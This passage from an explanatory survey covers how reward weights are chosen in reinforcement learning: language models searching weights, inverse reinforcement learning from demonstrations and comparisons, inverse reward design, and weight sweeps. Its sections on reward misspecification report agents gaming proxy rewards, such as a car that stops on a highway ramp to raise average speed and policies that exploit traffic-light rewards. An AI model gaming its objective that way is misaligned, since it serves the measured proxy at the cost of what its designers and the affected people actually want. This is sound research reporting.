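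This check matters because some errors look like bad weights. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer account, describes a test in which the group deliberately turned the collision penalty into a reward. The separate check found the mistake. When GPT-4o was given the whole function in a prompt modelled on Eureka, it changed only the weights, even after being told that the code contained errors.

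GPT-4o then estimates the typical size of each term and proposes five sets of weights that bring the terms to a similar scale. After each round of training, another prompt is used to summarise the logs, and GPT-4o suggests which weights to raise, lower or fine-tune. Starting from balanced weights, the search needed 0.4 rounds on average to meet the requirements, and without the balancing step it needed 1.2.

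In a harder test, Guanwen Xie and colleagues multiplied the energy weight by 500. GPT-4o identified that the vehicles were saving energy at the expense of data collection. It cut the weight by a factor of five, then took larger steps until the overflows decreased, and smaller ones after that. Recovery took an average of 5.2 adjustments over five trials, compared with 6.4 without the log summaries and 8.6 with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

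The arithmetic of this recovery is fairly simple, since four cuts by a factor of five would reduce the weight 625-fold. Knowing which weight to change is harder. The Eureka-style prompt tended to raise other weights at random instead of lowering the energy penalty, and needed many more rounds. But the test had only one wrong weight and an obvious symptom. Several moderately wrong weights could be harder to diagnose, because their effects can mask one another. Each adjustment produces five sets of weights, so 5.2 adjustments require about 26 training runs if every set gets its own agent.

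Other groups use a conventional optimiser to set the weights. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, found language models better at choosing reward terms than at weighting them. They set the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores to pick the next weights to try. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also optimises the reward terms this way. These findings may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

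### Racing without a fitness function

Sony AI's system for the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, described in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, has no numerical outer objective during the search. A person supplies one sentence asking for an agent that wins races, obeys the rules and shows good sportsmanship, along with documentation of the game's data. Each of four rounds then works as follows:

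1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum, and chooses the weights.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the judge's earlier preferences.
3. The system trains an agent on each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of agents, using video and driving data from the start of a race, and a statistical model turns these choices into a ranking.
5. A person watches the winner and writes comments for the next round.

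The judge agreed with human players 74% of the time, close to the 79% rate of agreement among the players themselves. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than chance and each round supplied only ten.

The benchmark was GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward function that experts had refined over time. In the final evaluation, agents started last against 19 computer-controlled cars. An agent counted as finishing last if it exceeded GT Sophy's limits on time spent in collisions or off the track. The table gives counts of results from ten searches with each method.

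| Method | Within the limits | Better average place than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 3 |
| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 | 1 |
| Full system, with a language model's comments | 3 | 1 |

Replacing the person's comments hurt results far more than cutting the number of candidates. The judge could pick the better of two agents almost as reliably as a person, but the next reward function also depended on someone explaining what was wrong with the chosen agent.

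The weights seem to account for much of the difference between good and bad rewards. When the Sony team adjusted the weights in the generated functions, almost all of them could be made to match the best one nearly perfectly, with an average correlation close to 1. The functions therefore had much the same terms, and GPT-4o had set the weights without any special tuning.

An appendix tests whether changing only the weights could fix the final reward functions from two poor searches. The team tuned the weights to match the best search's reward on recorded driving, then trained new agents. One agent improved. The other finished in better positions but collided more, and it did not match the agent trained on the best search's reward.

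A likely reason is that correlation over recorded driving gives little weight to rare events. Two rewards can give similar scores to thousands of ordinary moments but differ on whether gaining a place is worth a collision, and a new agent will find and exploit that difference. The test also started from a reward already known to work, so it doesn't show that a search could have found those weights without that starting point.

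### What a person still supplies

The counts below are for one search and leave out repeat runs and final evaluations.

| Method | What a person supplies | Agents trained |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AutoRL | Reward terms, outer objective | 1,000 |
| Barfi | Main reward, heuristic bonus | 1, with changing weights |
| MORSE | Reward terms, success test, range of weights | 1, with restarts |
| Eureka | Task description, simulator code, fitness function | 80 |
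| RDA | Written instruction, simulator | 20 or 40 |
| ERFSL | Numerical requirements, description of the environment | About 5 per round |
| Gran Turismo | One-sentence goal, data documentation, comments each round | 20, plus a longer final run |

These runs need very different amounts of computing time. A full Gran Turismo run takes about ten days on one graphics card and a dozen PlayStations. The 20 agents in the search each trained for a fifth as long, which adds up to roughly 40 days of machine time. A whole MORSE run finishes in an afternoon.

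The methods also differ in how they set the trade-off between goals. With MORSE and ERFSL, a person specifies limits and requirements, such as how much torque or data loss is acceptable, but not how much speed a unit of torque is worth. In the Gran Turismo search, nobody specified how many places should offset a collision. GPT-4o set that trade-off whenever it wrote the weights, GPT-4.1 favoured some of the resulting agents over others, and one of the researchers commented on the winners.

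## Studies that infer weights from demonstrations and choices

Every method so far needs someone to state a goal as a score, a limit or a sentence. Many people can do a task without being able to state its goal in any of these ways. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but doubted that they could write down a reward for driving well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead takes a record of what someone did and looks for the reward, often just the weights, that would explain it.

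### Matching an expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng found a way to match an expert's performance without finding the expert's weights. Suppose the delivery robot is to learn from a human courier. Take each reward term (a "feature" in this literature), add up its discounted total over a trip, and average those totals over many trips. Call the resulting list of averages μ. A policy's return is then the weighted sum of these averages, written w·μ. If μ_E is the expert's list and μ is the learner's,

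|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ − μ_E‖

The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squares. If the two lists are within ε of each other, the two returns differ by at most ε for any weights of length at most 1.

Suppose the courier averages 12 minutes and 5 jolts per trip, and the robot averages 12.3 minutes and 5.4 jolts. The distance between the two lists of averages is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. An owner whose penalties are 0.6 per minute and 0.8 per jolt loses an average of 0.5 per trip by using the robot instead of the courier. No owner with weights of the same length loses more, so the limit holds even if the owner's weights are never identified.

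The algorithm gets close to the expert's averages as follows:

1. Start with any policy and record its averages.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a policy on those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until the margin is below ε.

Some random mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the expert's averages. Alternatively, a person can look through the policies and pick one.

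The match covers only averages, so a robot that drives fast on half its trips and slowly on the other half can match a courier who drives at a moderate speed on every trip. The reward terms also have to cover what the expert cares about, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to what they leave out.

For a reward with three terms that each run from 0 to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, Abbeel and Ng's theorem guarantees that about 2,900 demonstrations are enough to achieve, with 95% confidence, a return within 1 point of the expert's on a scale where the maximum is 10. In their driving experiment, however, a single two-minute demonstration was enough to copy a driving style.

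The simulated car drove faster than all the other traffic on a highway, and could use any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds and a person then picked a policy by inspection. The table shows the approximate share of time the car spent in collision and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

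| Style | Demonstration | Learned policy | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty (hit as many cars as possible) | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last two demonstrators collided equally often, one on purpose and the other through indifference. The weights reflect this difference. In the middle-lane style, the weight on staying in that lane was 0.813, much larger than the weight on collisions. However, the theory guarantees nothing about the weights themselves, so this result can't be relied on. The learned policies also didn't match the demonstrators in every respect. The nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32%.

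### A model of imperfect choice

Anyone who wants the weights, and not just a copy of the behaviour, runs into the problem that many different weights explain the same behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even weights of zero make any behaviour optimal, since nothing then matters. Many different mixtures of behaviour also produce the same averages. Their solution is to pick the most random distribution over trajectories that still matches the expert's averages, so that the model adds no preferences of its own. That distribution has the form

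P(trajectory) = exp(w·f) / Z

Here f lists the trajectory's totals on each term, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (When actions have uncertain results, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation.) Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Under this model, people sometimes choose worse options but rarely much worse ones.

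The weights that best fit the data come from following a gradient, which is simple:

gradient = the demonstrator's average totals − the model's expected totals

If the demonstrator has fewer jolts than the model expects, the penalty for jolts goes up. The weights stop changing when the averages match.

Suppose a driver has two routes to work. The smooth one takes 14 minutes with 2 jolts, and the quick one takes 10 minutes with 6 jolts. The driver takes the smooth route 75% of the time, so it is three times as likely as the quick one:

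w·(f_smooth − f_quick) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

If a is the penalty per minute and b the penalty per jolt, this becomes 4b − 4a = 1.10, or b = a + 0.275. That is one equation with two unknowns, and all of these weights satisfy it:

| Penalty per minute | Penalty per jolt | Minutes worth spending to avoid one jolt |
|---|---|---|
| −0.137 | 0.137 | No limit, since extra minutes are welcome |
| 0.1 | 0.375 | 3.7 |
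| 0.139 | 0.413 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.275 | 1.3 |

The gradient method, started from zero, returns the first row. With zero weights, the model's predicted averages are 12 minutes and 4 jolts, while the driver's actual averages are 13 minutes and 3 jolts. The method therefore raises the penalty for jolts and lowers the penalty for minutes below zero by the same amount, until the model predicts 75%. The resulting weights imply that the driver likes spending time in traffic, and the data don't rule this out.

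Watching the same choice a thousand more times would estimate the 75% more precisely, but determining the weights takes a different kind of choice. Suppose the driver also chooses between two routes with equally many jolts, one of them five minutes quicker, and takes the quicker one two thirds of the time. Then 5a = ln 2, so a is 0.139 and b is 0.413, and avoiding a jolt is worth about three minutes. Choosing whether to accept 8 extra minutes for 8 fewer jolts would not have helped, because it involves the same combination of a and b as the first choice.

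### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on twelve weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They split the data into about 13,000 trips, then discarded the short, circular and noisy ones. The road network had over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 totals, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They learned one set of weights from a fifth of the usable trips and tried to predict the route of each remaining trip from its start and end.

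| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin model searches for weights that make the driver's actual route score clearly higher than the alternatives, which works badly when drivers are inconsistent. The action-based model applies the exponential rule at each junction instead of to whole routes. All three learned models predicted routes better than assuming drivers take the fastest one, so the drivers were trading time against other things. The best two models perform similarly, but they model choices differently, which can affect the weights.

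Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. If a driver uses each route a third of the time, fitting the maximum-entropy model gives the routes equal rewards, but fitting the action-based model makes the separate route's reward lower by ln 2, or 0.69. At a weight of 0.139 per minute, that is equivalent to a five-minute delay that doesn't exist.

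Google later applied this family of methods to Google Maps, with hundreds of millions of road segments and recorded trips. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues reported that the new suggested routes matched the ones people took 16–24% more often. To keep the computation manageable, their method uses a probabilistic model near the traveller and a simpler shortest-path calculation further away. The measure rewards agreement with travellers, so the trade-offs reflect travellers' habits, and the interests of people who live along a popular shortcut count only if drivers care about them.

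### What behaviour can and cannot reveal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the complete set of rewards that make an observed policy optimal. Because this set is large, they suggested heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the others by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but a person's real preferences need not be the ones that maximise this margin.

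The delivery robot's four policies show that even a perfect expert's behaviour can reveal little about its weights. If a courier always drives like Even, with known penalties of 1 per minute and 0.5 per jolt, the penalty for a close pass could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) uses a task where the ranges vary much more in width. A submarine chooses among ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. Any weight on treasure between about 0.51 and 1 makes the most valuable one the best choice, whereas the second least valuable is best only between 0.06 and 0.07. How precisely an observer can infer the weight therefore depends on which treasure the submarine chooses.

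A person's mistakes reveal information about their preferences that perfect behaviour does not. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal policy almost never reveals how its owner would rank the other policies. If the person instead chooses by an exponential rule, an observer who knows that rule and has seen enough behaviour can work out how the person ranks every policy. In the route example, the observer can infer the size of the preference because the driver took the quick route on 25% of trips. A driver who always took the smooth route would show only that b is larger than a.

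Even then the reward remains uncertain, because two kinds of change to it leave behaviour the same. The first is adding the safe hint that Ng, Harada and Russell described, which cancels out over an episode. The second is moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. Suppose a courier avoids crossing a certain road, where 1% of crossings lead to a near miss. The courier may dislike crossing itself, with a penalty of 1 each time, or may dislike near misses, with a penalty of 100 each. Both penalties average 1 per crossing, so the courier would behave the same either way.

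Neither ambiguity matters while the robot works on the same road. But on a road where 10% of crossings end in a near miss, the two explanations imply penalties of 1 and 10. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a reward learned in one environment comes with no guarantee in another with different dynamics, however small the difference.

A hint also cancels only if the robot uses the same discount factor as the hint. If the hint assumes 0.99 and the robot uses 0.98, about a hundredth of Φ is left over at every step. With a Φ of 1,000 in the market square, the robot gains about 10 points for each step it spends there, which may well outweigh all its other rewards.

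These are worst cases over every possible reward, including strange ones that no designer would write. An engineer who has fixed the terms and wants only their weights is in a better position, because most of the troublesome rewards are not weighted sums of minutes, jolts and close passes. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the set of rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still in the set. Combining observations from several environments also reduces the ambiguity, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for people who choose with some randomness. A few crossings of the more dangerous road would be enough to tell the two couriers apart.

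### When the model of the person is wrong

These estimates all depend on an assumed link between what people want and what they do. Some errors in that assumption are harmless. If the driver is twice as consistent as the model assumes, every estimated weight comes out twice as large, but the exchange rate is still three minutes per jolt.

Other errors change the exchange rate itself. Suppose the driver fails to notice on half of all days that the quick route is open, and on the other days picks either route with equal probability. The smooth route still gets 75% of the trips. But the driver is indifferent between 4 extra minutes and 4 extra jolts, so a jolt is worth one minute. The model's estimate is three minutes because it treats every trip on the smooth route as a deliberate choice, including those when the driver didn't notice the alternative. More data of the same kind would make the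 estimate more precise without correcting it.

Skalse and Abate measure how large such errors can get in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They use a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. If the model assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong dynamics, there is always a true reward for which the estimate is off by about 0.5 or more. This is a problem because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and much research suggests that people do not discount by a constant factor at all.

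A further theorem shows that no continuous model of behaviour is safe against small errors in the observed policy. For example, a driver who takes the smooth route 51% of the time and one who takes it 49% of the time have weak preferences in opposite directions, but behave almost identically. The problem is often less serious than it sounds, because the distance ignores how strongly a person feels. Misreading someone who barely cares does them little harm, though it could matter if a designer reused the weights where the stakes were higher.

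There is some evidence that better models of people reduce errors in the estimated reward. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors, which shrank as the models improved. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve the models: adding known human biases by hand, or learning the model of behaviour from data. The second is limited by a result of Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that a learner cannot reliably infer both a person's goals and their irrationality from one record of behaviour just by preferring the simplest joint explanation. A driver who avoids the quick route because they hate jolts leaves the same record as one who overlooks it, and neither explanation is obviously simpler.

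Junlin Lu and colleagues infer weights from demonstrations that contain mistakes. They first train a weight-conditioned policy, which takes the weights as an input, and run it with many different weights. They then add wasted steps to three quarters of the recorded results to imitate mistakes, and train a second network to infer the weights from the results. The trained network takes less than a second per demonstrator, whereas the two older methods they compare it with must search again each time.

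On the submarine task, the network put the weight in the right range for all ten treasures, whether or not the demonstrations included wasted steps. The older methods did so for eight or nine. However, programs produced all the demonstrations, and the only errors in both training and testing were one or two unnecessary steps, so the network wasn't tested on the other kinds of mistakes people make.

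Some of the network's estimates were also far off. In a game of collecting coloured items, it estimated one demonstrator's weight on red items as 0.07 when the true weight was 0.30, even with no wasted steps in the demonstration. Across that game's four demonstrators, the new method still had much smaller errors than the older methods, one of which put about 99% of the weight on saving time for nearly every demonstrator.

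### Asking people to compare

Some tasks are too hard to demonstrate. Few people can steer every joint of a robot arm, for example, but most can watch two movements and pick the better one. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn the weights from such comparisons.

A common model of the answers is the formula from the route example, with two trajectories instead of two routes. Each answer provides little information, so the choice of questions matters. Suppose the longest an owner would wait to avoid one close pass might be any whole number of minutes from 1 to 16, with each figure equally likely. Asking whether 1.5 minutes is too long will probably rule out only one figure. Asking about 8.5 minutes rules out eight whatever the answer, and three more questions that each halve the remaining figures identify the right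 one, if the answers are reliable. Sadigh and colleagues' system automates this choice by constructing pairs of trajectories so that either answer rules out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

In simulated driving, this approach converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not construct new ones. Sadigh and colleagues then ran a study with real users. They also warn that the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training. For example, if an owner has only compared trips on wide pavements, those comparisons provide very little information about how the owner weighs close passes.

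Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, argue for using both demonstrations and comparisons. Good demonstrations are hard to get from robots' users, and learning many weights from comparisons alone is slow. A rough demonstration can first narrow the range of weights, and comparisons can then refine them.

### When demonstrators disagree

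Two couriers may drive differently because they want different things, and averaging their behaviour would hide this. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) learn a separate reward from each demonstrator and combine these rewards in a weighted sum. They divide each reward by the return that its demonstrator's policy achieves, so that the scales are comparable. They then infer the weights from one person's answers to pairwise comparisons.

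They tested the idea in a small grid world where an agent had 50 steps to deliver parcels, help people and clean dirty tiles, with fragile vases in the way. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. The agent's own task reward covered only deliveries. After 25 comparisons, the agent usually divided its effort in roughly the proportions the simulated judge wanted. It broke more vases when the judge favoured deliveries, because the delivery reward did not penalise breaking them.

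Peschl and colleagues also trained an agent that had only the two demonstrators' rewards, using a hostile judge who always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both rewards penalised breaking vases, so any combination of them with positive weights did too. This protection depends on every demonstrator behaving safely, because a hostile judge could exploit the reward learned from a single careless one.

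In a second task, the agent had to rescue six people from a burning room and spend its remaining time at a fire extinguisher. MORAL used 25 comparisons, while a method that learned a single reward from comparisons alone used 1,000. The MORAL agent saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher, while the other agent saved 5.6 and spent only 12. MORAL also had 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire, so the test favoured it. Still, the result suggests that far fewer comparisons are needed when they only have to set weights between existing reward terms.

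The judge in that task gave people strict priority over the fire. Weights cannot fully express a strict priority, but some weights still led to the policy the judge ranked highest.

Peschl and colleagues used only programs as judges. When they made 10% of the answers random, the agent's balance between objectives moved noticeably further from the judge's target, and real people may well be less consistent than that. The method also does not resolve disagreement among the demonstrators. They supply the reward terms, but the one person who answers the comparisons decides whose wishes count for more.

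### Hand-set weights as evidence

The weights a designer writes down also reveal the designer's preferences. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, treats these weights as evidence of what the designer wants, given the particular environments the designer had in mind.

In their example, a robot has to reach a target across open country. The designer wants it to prefer dirt paths to grass, tests some weights on a map with both, and is satisfied with the result. The real terrain also contains lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that takes the weights literally applies no penalty to lava and walks through it if that is the shortest way.

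Inverse reward design asks which true weights would have led a sensible designer to write these ones. It assumes that

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true return in the test environment)

where the return is that of the behaviour the written weights produce there, and β says how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights. The test map had both dirt and grass, so the designer would have noticed a badly wrong balance between them. But it had no lava, so the written weight on lava made no difference to anything the designer saw. It is no evidence at all, and the robot is left with whatever it believed about lava beforehand.

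Uncertainty about the lava's value is not enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose each square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, and crossing three squares saves 5 points of walking. On average the lava is worth nothing, so a robot that maximises its expected return still crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the unfavourable possibilities. In the worst case here, crossing loses 30 points to save 5, so the robot goes round.

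The same caution makes the robot avoid new things that are harmless. A delivery robot tuned in summer would take long detours around the first fallen leaves, because its designer's weights don't show that leaves are safe. Someone would have to tell it so, or let it watch a courier walk through them.

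## Experiments that vary the weights and record the behaviour

In the lava example, one weight had no effect on the behaviour that the designer saw. A sweep is the direct way to measure how much behaviour depends on a weight. The designer trains the same learner several times, changing one weight between runs, and compares the resulting agents. Sweeps take a lot of compute because each setting of the weight needs at least one full training run, and usually several to separate the effect of the weight from chance.

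### Walking, trotting and bouncing

A four-legged robot can move at a given speed in several ways, and an energy penalty can determine which one it learns. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a 12 kg robot with 12 motors. Apart from penalties for drifting sideways and turning, the reward at each step was

R = survival bonus − 20 × |speed − target speed| − 0.04 × power

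with speeds in metres per second and power in watts. At these weights, missing the target by 0.1 metres per second costs as much as using 50 watts. The survival bonus is 20 times the target speed, so a robot that stands still and uses no power scores exactly zero. Without the bonus, it would lose reward at every step and could do better by falling over, which ends the episode.

Fu and colleagues used the same weights, 20 and 0.04, to train a separate policy for each of three target speeds. The table compares the simulated robot's energy use per metre with that of a conventional controller, which follows a pre-programmed sequence of footfalls.

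| Target speed (m/s) | Learned gait | Energy, learned | Energy, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk, one foot after another | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot, diagonal legs together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce, airborne for about half of each cycle | 90.7 | 93.9 |

A single weighting of speed against energy use produced all three gaits without anyone programming them, because the most energy-efficient way to move depends on how fast the robot has to go. Trotting is efficient at around 0.9 metres per second, but walking uses less energy at lower speeds and bouncing uses less at higher speeds.

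The experiment shows that the energy term matters, but it gives much less evidence about the value 0.04, because the only other weight Fu and colleagues report is zero. Without the energy term, every policy tapped its feet at high frequency, which wastes energy and can burn out the motors of a real robot. The change from tapping to a usable gait must happen somewhere between 0 and 0.04, but the study doesn't locate that point or show what happens above 0.04.

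The energy term also replaced the separate penalties that designers of walking robots often add for torque, sudden changes in torque, slipping feet, joint speed and large actions. All five quantities fell during training even though none was in the reward, so the designer had fewer weights to set.

The learned gait depended on the training terrain as well as the weights. Fu and colleagues had trained the robot on slightly uneven ground. When they trained it with the same reward on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits.

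### Misweighted rewards and stronger learners

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, instead kept each reward fixed and varied the ability of the learner. Their agents controlled traffic, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient and played the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed rewards, called proxies, for these tasks, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a separate "true" reward.

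Four of the proxies were misweighted: they contained the right objectives but gave them the wrong relative importance. For example, one traffic reward covered both travel time and acceleration but penalised acceleration too lightly. The other five measured an objective incorrectly, left one out, or covered only part of the road network.

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In some tasks the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

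Their main example is a car joining a busy highway. The true reward concerned commuting time, but the proxy used the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the average speed higher. As an invented example, suppose there are twenty cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops, twenty travel at 30 and one at 0, which raises the average to 28.6 even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

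No weight was wrong in that example, since the flaw lay in what the reward measured. Sorting the nine proxies by type of flaw suggests that wrong weights were the milder problem:

| Flaw | Proxies | True reward fell with network size | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only part of the road covered | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the misweighted proxy that failed, the penalty for lane changes was too small. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish how often wrong weights do harm. The misweighted *Riverraid* reward in the first row did no damage as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained one agent for longer, its true reward rose at first and then declined. True reward can also be poor from the start without ever falling. One of the researchers labelled policies by their true reward relative to the others, and judged 16 of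 22 policies from the misweighted traffic tasks to be problematic.

In most tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even for agents that exploited the proxy. A designer who checked the proxy by comparing its scores with sound judgements of recorded behaviour might therefore have approved it. The results also mean that weights tuned on a small network may stop working on a large one.

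Newer systems still have flaws of this kind. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies by self-play, in which copies of the agent share the road. The policies did worse on standard benchmarks than an earlier system, Gigaflow. The researchers traced the gap to failures including reward hacking at traffic lights (collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend) and the lack of an incentive to stop at stop signs. Changing the weights on the existing reward terms could not create that incentive.

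### Wide safe ranges and a sudden failure

Sweeps that keep the learner fixed often find that a weight can change a great deal without much effect. The simulated arms in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* provide the most detailed evidence. The project trained more than 500 policies, each of which could take from 12 to 72 hours. In the main task, an arm with 26 muscles had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward was

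R = w_b × (correct press) − w_d × (distance to the button) − w_e × (effort)

The researchers started with weights of 8 for the bonus, 1 for distance and 1 for effort, then varied one weight at a time.

Without the effort term, bonus weights from 0.5 to 100 all gave perfect accuracy, but the larger ones slowed learning. Training converged after 12 million steps at a weight of 8, 17 million at 50 and 24 million at 100. With a bonus weight of 0.25 or no bonus, the arms typically reached the right button but failed to press it. Distance weights from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference to accuracy when there was no effort term.

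The effort penalty, by contrast, began to reduce success at weights of about 2 or more, depending on which of four formulas the study used. The weights tested ranged from 0.05 to 20. Above 10, three of the four formulas produced arms that could not complete the task or could press only the nearest button. An arm penalised heavily for changes in torque did not move at all, while one penalised for accelerating its joints rose but never bent. Performance was least sensitive to the weight when the formula penalised only the squared muscle signals.

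The bonus and the distance term both reward moving towards the button, so their exact balance matters little. The effort penalty conflicts with both, and an arm can always avoid it by keeping still.

The delivery robot can likewise stay in the depot, which scores zero. At the original weights, it loses 15 points on the fast trip and 17 on the slow one. If it also earns 20 points for delivering the parcel, the fast trip scores 5. Raising all three penalty weights by half leaves the exchange rates between minutes, jolts and close passes unchanged, but the trips now lose 22.5 and 25.5 points, so the robot does best by never leaving. With a delivery reward of 100, the owner could multiply the penalty weights by more than six before this happened. The safe range for one weight therefore depends on the others, and a sweep of one weight at a time can easily miss this.

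### A hundredfold change with a threefold effect

A weight can also change one aspect of behaviour without changing the main result. In *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control*, Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026) trained agents to reduce heat flow through a fluid layer by adjusting the temperatures of ten segments of its lower wall. They penalised large temperature differences between neighbouring segments and varied the penalty's weight over a hundredfold range.

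The results are only indirect evidence about reward weights, because the penalty was part of the training loss (the quantity that network updates are meant to reduce) rather than the reward. A penalty in the loss acts directly on each action, whereas one in the reward counts towards the return, so an agent can learn to accept one rough action now to avoid several later.

In the table, roughness is the average squared difference between neighbouring segments. The Nusselt number measures heat flow and was 2.48 without any control.

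| Smoothness weight | Roughness | Nusselt number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.729 | 1.879 |
| 0.05 | 0.580 | 1.865 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 1.904 |
| 0.05, range over three random seeds | 0.568–0.687 | 1.834–2.111 |

Raising the weight from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the roughness to a third, with most of the change between 0.05 and 0.5. The heat flow varied less across the three weights than across three runs with identical weights. Cavallazzi and colleagues suggest that many policies reduce heat flow about equally well, and that the penalty gently guides training towards the smooth ones.

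They also varied the weight of a penalty on abrupt changes over time, again by a factor of 100. This had no clear effect, as the differences were no larger than those between random seeds. They did only one training run for each altered weight, so the comparison could detect only large effects.

### What makes a weight matter

The sensitive and insensitive cases differ most clearly in whether the reward terms conflict. When the delivery robot's smoother route is also slower, each increase in the penalty for jolts brings the robot closer to choosing that route over the faster one. If the terms don't conflict, a term only breaks ties, as the length penalty does between equally correct answers, and its size hardly matters.

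Even when objectives conflict, the best policy may stay the same over a wide range of weights and then switch, as the geometry of the Pareto front implies. A sweep will therefore show behaviour that is robust to the weights unless it crosses the edge of such a range, where behaviour changes suddenly. The arm study found both patterns, since effort weights below 1 mostly worked and those above 10 mostly did not.

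Whether a weight appears to affect behaviour also depends on what is measured. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so it hides differences in how an arm presses the button. One arm trained with a bonus of 0.5 touched the side of the buttons before pressing them properly, and some arms with low distance weights used the back of the hand and needed several attempts. In the fluid experiment, heat flow alone would suggest that the smoothness weight did nothing.

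### Policies that take the weights as input

Retraining for every new set of weights is slow, and sometimes the weights change faster than retraining can keep up. In the earlier mining example, each weight is the price of a mineral, which changes over time. Natarajan and Tadepalli studied learning under changing weights in 2005. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied deep neural networks to the problem. Its network takes the weights as an input and estimates each action's future return on each objective separately. An action's score is the sum of these estimates, each multiplied by its current weight. The paper also introduced a test task called Minecart.

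In 2025, Disney Research used a weight-conditioned policy to control simulated characters and a two-legged robot. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, in *AMOR*, divided the reward for copying a recorded movement into seven terms, including the positions of the upper and lower body, velocity and smoothness. Training worked as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, draw seven random weights that add up to 1.
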